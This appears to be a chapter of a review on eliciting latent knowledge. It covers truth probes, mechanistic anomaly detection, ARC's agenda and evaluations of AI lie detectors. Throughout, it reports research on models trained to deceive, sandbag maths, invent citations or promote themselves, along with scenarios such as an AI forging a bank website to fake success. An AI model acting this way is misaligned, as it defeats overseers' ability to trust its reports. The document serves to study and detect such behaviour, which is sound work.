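Even when Alice is honest, the labels are ambiguous, because the correct answer in her prompts is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe that fits these labels could be detecting either what is true or what the model will say, and these differ only in Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues noticed this ambiguity and found that probes on the middle layers usually detected what is true.

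In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a small game to analyse the ambiguity, which he calls "perfect aliasing", meaning that two candidate labels agree on every training example. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe on those trials to detect one is the same computation as training it to detect the other.

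On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Let s be the probe's score, x₁ a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and x₀ a random one where it is 0. Ignoring ties, the probe's AUROC for the truth is

P(s(x₁) > s(x₀)).

The prescribed answer is 0 on x₁ and 1 on x₀, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is

P(s(x₀) > s(x₁)) = 1 − P(s(x₁) > s(x₀)).

A probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always add up to 1, so a probe with 0.1 for the truth has 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The 0.1 could therefore mean that the probe is reading the prescribed answer while the model still represents the truth. Researchers can't conclude from it alone that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

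### The ally and the rival

To find out which explanation was right, Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by reinforcement learning. The models earned 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. They earned 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one. Each model replied with one of two letters, whose meanings changed on every trial so that a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a particular letter. For comparison, Jayabahu instructed other models to deceive rivals.

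One set of probes learned from ally trials only. Another learned from ally and rival trials together, always with the true bit as the label. Their AUROCs on new rival trials, at the final layer, were:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
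| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the probes trained on allies gave almost perfectly reversed readings, although the activations still contained the true bit. The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was wrong about half the time, but their probes mostly matched the truth. The ambiguity in the labels therefore doesn't determine which feature a probe will pick up.

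In the models that gave reversed readings, the ally-trained probes were often perfectly accurate at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. This fits the quirky models, where probes also worked better at middle layers. A developer couldn't fix the final-layer probe by reversing it, because it would then be wrong about allies.

A probe can score perfectly on cases people can check and still fail on cases they cannot. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each wording. These probes' AUROCs on the rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe and the unchanged one were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so someone who could check only those trials would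 have had no reason to prefer either. On the rival trials, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986 respectively.

### A remedy that needs examples of deception

Jayabahu's remedy is to train on cases where the candidate labels differ. A probe that reads the prescribed answer gets the rivals in such a training set wrong. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and the paper doesn't compare probes trained on equal numbers, so part of their advantage could come from the extra data.

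The larger difficulty is that the remedy requires deceptive examples with correct labels. A developer who hasn't yet caught a model deceiving anyone has no such examples. For the SmartVault, a trusted operator could create some by staging thefts, but only with tricks that people can devise.

The probes in the main experiment may also have been detecting a copy of the secret bit, because the prompt stated it outright. In another version, the model had to infer the bit. For example, one queue held 74 items and another 21, and a rule in the prompt turned the comparison into a 0 or 1. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both allies and rivals did no better than guessing up to layer 16, but was perfectly accurate deeper in the network. This suggests that it was detecting something the model had computed. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably when they had to infer the bit, so this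 version didn't reproduce the most striking result.

Probes trained on both groups also failed to transfer from the stated bit to the inferred one. On one Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes trained on the inferred bit were perfect. Probes that separated truth from the prescribed answer in one task did not detect truth in general.

### Other features that go along with truth

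The answer a model is about to give is only one of the features that usually agree with truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes against three others. Some of these probes came from research on instructed lies. For each feature, the researchers built a dataset in which it pointed away from the truth:

| Feature | How the dataset separates it from truth |
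|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward false answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely |
| A character's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may not say so |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer uses them |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a simple probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflicted with the instructions, and this probe passed all three tests. This supports separating truth from the features that usually accompany it during training. But developers can separate only the features they have thought of, and they need examples in which they know the truth.

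In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across different kinds of truth. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics. A probe trained on any one of these generally worked on the others, but the AUROC fell to about 0.55 on two further datasets.

One of these datasets contained flattering lies. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. This is close to the case ELK is about, because the model tells a person what they already believe.

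In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Under this labelling, a probe that detected truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected what the user expected would have an AUROC near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes did neither consistently. That inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the probes to detect truth, though a low score under this labelling would not be a problem in itself.

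A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So some direction in the activations works across all of them, even though training on a single kind of truth doesn't find it. Training the model to act as a chatbot may have made this direction harder to find. Probes trained on four kinds of truth detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B model before that training and 0.62 after it.

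### Whose truth does a role-playing model represent?

Personas complicate this further, because a model can assert things that are false in the real world but true for its character. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded both as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, since a false answer can harm a user even if it suits the character.

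At first, a probe could have separated the true and false answers just by detecting whether the prompt described a character. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. Many of the eight probes failed, and this version was especially hard. The new probe separated true from false answers best.

Ghosh (2026), in a November post titled *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Without the persona, the models accepted 3–6% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time. With it, they accepted 41–89%, and their truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

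This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that historical role-play barely changed how Llama 3.3 70B represented falsehoods from a character's era. The findings may be compatible, since a probe's reading can move towards "true" and still stay on the false side. The experiments also differed in their models, statements and the positions where activations were read. In the main Llama experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues had to use a late layer because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at some earlier layers once the text was in a chat format.

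Other kinds of training changed the readings much more. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. On the probes' scale from false (0) to true (1), readings for false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 after this training, compared with 0.05 after role-play training. When challenged, the misaligned Llama model defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for models trained on role-play.

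In such a case, a probe could work properly and still give a false answer, because training may have changed what the model treats as true. No reporter can recover knowledge that the model has lost. The experiment doesn't show that training changed the model in this way, since the probes may partly measure plausibility, but the change in behaviour makes it a reasonable interpretation.

Ghosh also tested whether the models were using the direction that the probes read. Removing it from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. Readings from a separate probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated strongly with the answers (0.82–0.94), but that probe accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. So the persona must have changed the answers mostly by some other route. Ghosh is fairly confident about the shift but less sure of the mechanism, and tested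 only linear probes.

Experiments that push activations along a probe's direction support the same conclusion. In Jayabahu's rewarded Gemma model, pushing along the direction that identified the truth perfectly made at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along a direction shared by all the kinds of truth they studied slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind increased it.

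The probes could still be useful despite these results, because a model that is deceiving someone might represent the truth without using it to choose its words. But to show that the feature a probe finds meets ARC's causal condition for knowledge, researchers would also have to test whether changing that feature changes a SmartVault predictor's forecast.

### Can any probe detect every truth?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can be right about every sentence, however well developers train it. The argument applies Alfred Tarski's result that a sufficiently expressive language can't fully define its own truth. One example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it as false, and if it is false, the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. If scores can fall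 between 0 and 1, the simplest paradox, "This sentence is not true", can consistently score one half, but the problem returns with a sentence that says its own score is below one half. Jansma also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B that was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary sentences and erratic on paradoxical ones. The argument rules out a universal truth probe but matters little for ordinary questions. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal doesn't depend on the probe's output, so no paradox prevents a probe from answering correctly.

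## Can an answer be flagged because it looks right for an unusual reason?

A reporter has to translate what the predictor knows into human terms. An owner who only wants to avoid bad plans could manage with just a warning whenever the predictor forecasts a good picture for an unusual reason. The warning wouldn't reveal whether the cause was a photograph, a fake diamond or something nobody has a word for, but the owner could still refuse the plan.

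Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the model produced it for a different internal reason than usual. ARC turned to this idea after its 2022 competition, and Christiano described it that November in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC looks at how the model handles a case, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. This is because a strange-looking plan may protect the diamond in the ordinary way, and a plan made of familiar commands may hide a theft.

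### The usual reason for an intact diamond

Developers first collect trusted cases, where the cameras show the diamond and it really is there. The model's forecasts for these cases share a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the image hardly changes from one moment to the next.

The developers then need an explanation of why the model forecasts this pattern. The explanation has to start from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the kind of inputs it receives, and show how the arithmetic produces the pattern. Saying that the model learned from real footage and that real diamonds stay put isn't enough, because that would be true of any good predictor. One predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object that stays where it is. Another might simulate physics, where the picture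 stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The developers don't have to know which part of the model represents the diamond, since they can identify it as whatever usually causes the picture.

The last step is to check whether the same explanation covers a new case. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation fails because it relies on the diamond's atoms staying in place. The picture stayed the same because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, light from the diamond no longer produces the picture.

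ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond would appear for an unusual reason. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. If the diamond still appeared for the usual reason after a robber's actions, ARC thinks one could plausibly call those actions "not stealing the diamond".

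The same test might catch a model that forecasts honestly during training only because it expects honesty to help it survive, and then starts lying once people rely on it. Its first lie would come from a different mechanism than its earlier answers, so a detector could flag the lie even if nobody had seen the model lie before.

### A detector made from probes

Nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large network, but a statistical substitute is easy to build. Mallen and colleagues tested one on their quirky models, which answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob.

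They placed a probe at every layer and recorded each probe's log-odds for a question. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so they are positive when the probe favours "true", negative when it favours "false" and zero when it is undecided. The readings from all the layers form a list x. From Alice's easy questions, the researchers calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. These two define a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that curve:

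d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

This distance is large when a case departs from the average in a way that trusted cases rarely do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two layers, that each reading has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. For readings a and b, the formula becomes

d = √[(a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19].

If both readings are 1, the distance is √(0.2/0.19) ≈ 1.03. If the first is 1 and the second is −1, it is √(3.8/0.19) ≈ 4.47. Neither reading in the second pair is unusual on its own, but the two almost never occur together in trusted cases. A quirky model could produce this combination, because its middle layers tend to keep the correct answer while its later layers sometimes switch to Bob's.

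The detector never saw an example with Bob's name during training. Mallen and colleagues then tested whether it scored Bob's hard questions higher than Alice's hard questions, so that difficulty alone could not separate the two groups. With the best kinds of probe, the average AUROC was 0.95. It was close to 1 on most datasets and lower on three where the models behaved much the same for both characters. On those three, probes on contrast pairs scored 0.90 for capitals, 0.88 for book authors and 0.75 for science questions.

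A developer can't tell from an AUROC how large a distance should trigger a flag. Mallen and colleagues point out that this cut-off may be hard to choose when all the trusted cases are easy, because truthful answers to hard questions may also lie far from the centre. The method also falls short of what ARC wants in a more basic way, because a Gaussian describes which combinations of readings are common but not why they occur. It can therefore flag an unusual internal state that has an ordinary cause.

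### When the name gives the answer away

Every trusted case in that experiment contained Alice's name, and every case the detector should flag contained Bob's, so a detector could succeed by flagging any case without Alice's name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made that shortcut harder by using 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. The trusted cases used 4 names from the first group, and the test used the other 12 from that group and 12 from the second.

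They first tried Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations of Mistral 7B, with one pair of names and then with many. The extra names made detection easier only on modular addition, and often made it much harder on other datasets. This supports the suspicion that detectors had been using the name, though the original method used probe readings, so the test is not an exact rerun.

Johnston and colleagues then tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC on four datasets where both models had learned to treat the two groups of characters differently:

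| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but their results on other tasks were mixed. On city populations, the average detector worked well on Mistral and no better than guessing on Llama, although the researchers tried partly different methods on the two models. The researchers also needed correct labels to identify the best detectors, so the best results overstate how well those detectors would work in use. Results were generally worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

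Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test cases did modestly better than those that saw only trusted cases. The researchers compare learning from the test cases to improving a detector gradually as anomalies turn up, and learning only from trusted cases to catching an anomaly the first time it happens. A SmartVault owner who can lose the diamond only once needs to catch the first anomaly.

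The detectors flagged the second group of characters about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. For one detector on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.841 on questions where the two groups agreed and 0.807 where they disagreed. This may be a success in ARC's sense, since a right answer reached by the wrong rule still has an unusual cause. But the detectors may also have been responding to whatever the model had learned about the names.

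Using several detectors at once helped little. Scores from two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97, so the methods mostly succeeded and failed together. Another family of detectors estimated how much the model's answer would change if parts of its computation were altered, which is closer to measuring why the model gave that answer. These detectors were somewhat more independent and sometimes did a little better than chance at layers where activations were uninformative. But they were worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

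### Telling real successes from fake ones

Roger and colleagues had already built four datasets for a closely related task, in which several measurements all indicate success and a detector must classify that success as real or fake. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted part, where tampering sometimes makes all of them indicate success falsely. The detector gets no labels showing which untrusted cases are fake.

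For the miniature vaults written in Python, the researchers wrote 29 easy templates for actions that never make a missing diamond look present, and 76 harder ones for actions that can. The training set had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements showed the diamond as present when it was missing.

The second dataset is closer to judging an AI's plans. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. In one story, the AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to forge the company's bank website instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the website, calling the bank and examining the transactions. GPT-4 also judged whether the money would really be there, so the labels treated as correct in this dataset are a model's judgements too.

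One method, which resembles anomaly detection, trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes will look even less like the trusted cases than real ones do. Like the detectors trained on contradictions, it beat simple baselines on every dataset except the one about whether programs were correct. But on the stories, both methods fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels, which was almost perfect. An ordinary probe trained only on trusted stories had an AUROC clearly below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Some feature that correlated with success in the trusted stories must have correlated with deception in the others.

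Roger and colleagues give two reasons why tampering may be easier to detect than other latent knowledge. First, a failed attempt to tamper often leaves measurements that contradict each other, whereas a failed attempt to protect the diamond usually leaves them all negative. Second, when the measurements agree, they agree for different reasons in real and fake cases.

They illustrate the second point with an imaginary robot that understands how the predictor works on trusted cases but doesn't know what a diamond is. The robot follows the predictor's computation for one measurement and then guesses the others. If the success is real, it recognises the step that usually makes the measurements agree, so it expects the others to be positive too. If the success is fake, the first result is produced in a way the robot hasn't seen before, so it can't say what the others will be.

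This works only if the predictor has such a shared step. A model that forecasts whether a program will pass its tests might check only the lines that each test runs, without working out whether the whole program is correct. However, the researchers mainly blame the low scores on the program dataset on their models being poor at predicting both the test results and whether a program was correct.

### Tampering among the trusted cases

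ARC's plan seems to need trusted cases with no tampering, but even those might not be enough. A good predictor always assigns some probability to tampering, so the best explanation of its forecasts may include tampering alongside the ordinary causes. That explanation would cover the photograph as well as the diamond, so the photograph would not be flagged as unusual.

ARC assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the good-looking forecasts in the training set. Any group of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those forecasts is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good group fails to explain it.

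Suppose that, in training, the diamond appears safe 90% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 9.5% because a guard stops the thief, and 0.5% because of a photograph. Let ε be 1%. The first two reasons explain 99.5% of cases, so they form a plausibly good group without the photograph, and the detector flags any new case that depends on a photograph. It doesn't flag cases where the guard stops the thief, because the other two reasons explain only 90.5%, short of the required 99%, so every plausibly good group includes the guard.

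Suppose instead that the photograph accounts for 2% and the guard for 8%. The two honest reasons explain only 98%, so no group is plausibly good without the photograph, and the detector doesn't flag it. Raising ε to 3% would fix this, but the detector would then also flag any harmless reason that accounts for less than 3%. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, since developers can either make ε smaller by preparing the training set more carefully or ask the AI for plans that rely on common reasons.

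### Mistaking a new defence for a theft

ARC is more concerned that the detector might flag good ideas. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any training case, it usually looked safe because nobody touched it. A good new defence against a robber would then be as unusual as a photograph over the camera lens, and the detector might reject both. If it did, the system could protect the diamond only in ways it had already used.

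A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. Suppose the predictor forecasts both the plate and camera readings. If a new defence works, both forecasts depend on the diamond still being there, but if a robber fakes both readings, they depend on the tampering. A detector could trace the two forecasts back to their nearest shared cause and accept any plan for which that cause is the usual one. In 2022 ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but it had mostly set the idea aside until it knew how explanations would work.

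Roger and colleagues describe a related false alarm in methods based on signs of failed tampering. If a robber attacks the cameras and the SmartVault protects them, the failed attack may leave the same signs as a successful one.

A detector that rejected every new kind of defence could still be useful. ARC notes that a system may find plans too complicated for any person to understand while the diamond still appears for the usual reason. For some other purposes, such as catching a model that starts to lie, sending unusual cases to people for a closer look may be enough.

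### What counts as an explanation?

All of this depends on a precise notion of explanation, which ARC said in 2022 it didn't yet have. Mathematical proof would be too strict a standard, because nobody expects to prove that a complicated physical simulation keeps diamonds in place. ARC hoped to formalise a weaker kind of reasoning, which treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection and can then be revised.

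ARC later settled on a working definition in *AlgZoo*, where explaining a model trained to optimise some loss means estimating that loss "mechanistically", by deducing it from the model's structure. *AlgZoo* also presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted, whereas even the smallest language models in the experiments above have hundreds of millions.

In 2025 ARC gave itself a clearer test. Eric Neyman explains in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that the aim is to predict a network's average output at least as accurately as someone could by running it on random inputs. With N random runs, the expected squared error is

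variance of the output / N.

ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation that allows an estimate at least this accurate, on average, with about the same amount of computation. Neyman concedes that "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but gives an example of how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, someone who relies on sampling concludes that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate counts those 100 results but assumes nothing about the remaining inputs without a structural reason.

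This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the disaster's probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that it required these three independent events could estimate each event's probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

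This plan still used anomaly detection. ARC would train a model to avoid outputs that a catastrophe detector flags, but a clever model might learn to fool the detector. A second detector would therefore flag outputs that pass the first one for an unusual reason, and training would penalise the model if either detector flagged its output.

### Where ARC's programme stands in 2026

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports the first substantial success. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple kind of neural network that passes numbers forward from layer to layer. ARC's method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and uses the weights to work out how that description changes at each layer, without ever running the network.

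For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They could also sometimes estimate probabilities about 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. The method often took longer to run than sampling on actual hardware, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

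These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the method would miss, so ARC expects to need additional "advice" about what to keep track of, updated at every training step. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. It has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

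*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives ARC researcher Mike Winer's own view of the programme. The plan is to watch a model's training, record structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Further training would then lower that estimate. Watching the training matters because a model's finished weights would be impossible to explain if they were thoroughly scrambled. Such scrambling could also hide a reporter's model of people.

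Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. He says nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't explain how it would work and doubts anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set this work aside while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

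David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that would remain even if ARC learned to explain low losses. A model's secret plan to misbehave later may not affect its performance in training, so an explanation that covers only what matters for performance could leave the plan out. Developers would need some reason to expect the explanation to include it. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, but wasn't sure Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

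Christiano also returned to ARC in 2026, as executive director. He thinks ARC is very likely right that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding these explanations is practical below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

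## How well do lie detectors work on current models, and how can anyone tell?

Researchers can build a lie detector without fully explaining how a network works, because the detector only has to separate a model's lies from its honest statements. It can be a probe on the model's activations, a set of follow-up questions, or another model that reads the transcript.

The SmartVault's owner could get a false report in two ways. The model may lie, saying something it believes to be false. Or, like the human simulator, it may have learned to report what people would believe, without checking whether it is true.

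Many lie detectors are trained on instructed lies. Researchers tell a model to deceive, ask it a question such as whether Paris is in France, and record its activations as it answers "no". To follow the instruction reliably, the model has to work out the true answer and avoid giving it. Its activations may therefore contain the true answer, the instruction and some sign of the conflict between them. A model hiding a secret may show the same signs.

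A human simulator may show none of these signs. Nobody has told it to deceive anyone, and it produces a false "safe" by the same steps as a true one. A detector trained on instructed lies could catch every such lie and still pass all of the simulator's false reports. To catch those, it would have to find out what the predictor's state represents as true and compare that with the report, which is the original problem.

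### Deciding what counts as a lie

Even for ordinary lies, researchers can't score a detector without knowing what the model believes, because a false statement may be a mistake. They usually ask the same question again without any pressure to lie and treat that answer as the model's belief.

Liars' Bench, a collection of transcripts published in 2025 for testing lie detectors, uses this approach. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one of the Liars' Bench settings. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see) tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

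In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such labels are often unreliable. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell strategic deception from this kind of behaviour, researchers would have to change what the model thinks its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes too.

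Role-play causes a different problem. In one test scenario, a secret service agent guarding a secure facility has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the agent, denied the breach but surrounded the denial with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. Comparing "I am Qwen" with what Gemini says in other conversations would lead them to count it as a lie, but Gemini may have believed it in that conversation.

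The researchers considered several ways around these problems. Looking for any statement that a model knows to be false removes the need to establish its motive, but researchers must still establish what it believes. Reading the model's written reasoning can settle clear cases, but this method labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. Training a model to hold a belief doesn't guarantee that it does. Studying agents doing realistic work offers better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say, but it also allows more innocent explanations for apparent deception.

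Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones, because nobody has enough examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Such a detector might still work, and they do not claim otherwise, but developers would want a demonstration before they delayed a product because of its warning.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

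In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to build better examples of lying models. They first reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Before any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

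The researchers then trained 13 organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some believe the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, invent citations in answers about AI safety, or subtly promote themselves over other models.

To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret and collected the original model's replies under that prompt. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the replies. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the corrected replies, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

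These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. In 60% of such cases, the Qwen 3.5 organisms assumed the gender they had been trained to believe. The Qwen 3.6 organisms did so in 78%. Even a firm belief would not produce 100%, because many of the questions also allow a neutral answer. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

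Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is circular. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has exposed. This circularity matters even more for a human simulator, a reporter that always answers as a person would. It never gives the true answer in a neutral setting, so researchers who relied on neutral questions would classify its false reports as honest mistakes.

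### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The Apollo probe learns from the activations of a model that states facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations where the model answers yes or no.
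- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the two answers.

They set the thresholds of the last three so that each flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

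For prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions and 64 prompts that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging because a detector that worked only on weak models would be of little use.

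The results were much worse on the organisms. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

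The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it still scored a random lie above a random honest reply about three times in four. But the threshold set on ordinary requests no longer separated them, so its balanced accuracy was close to chance. An auditor who didn't know which replies were lies would have had no obvious way to find a better threshold.

The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave the prompt about the user's gender to a Qwen model that had not been trained on the secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already close to chance, so they were poorly suited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted version, which suggests that training the secret into the model made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

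The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief. The judge also needs reasoning to read. On prompted lies it scored between 0.92 and 0.99 for most of the more capable models, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. We can therefore infer little from its score about how well it would detect lies from a model whose reasons don't appear in the text.

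Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may still help auditors who combine them with other evidence, but they think current methods are far from supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping".

Their checks also show how much a coding error can change a published result. An earlier version of the Apollo probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate (the share of honest cases that a detector wrongly flags). The code had calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the detector judged whole replies by their average score. Correcting the threshold lowered the figure for lies told in role-play from 96% to 73.2%.

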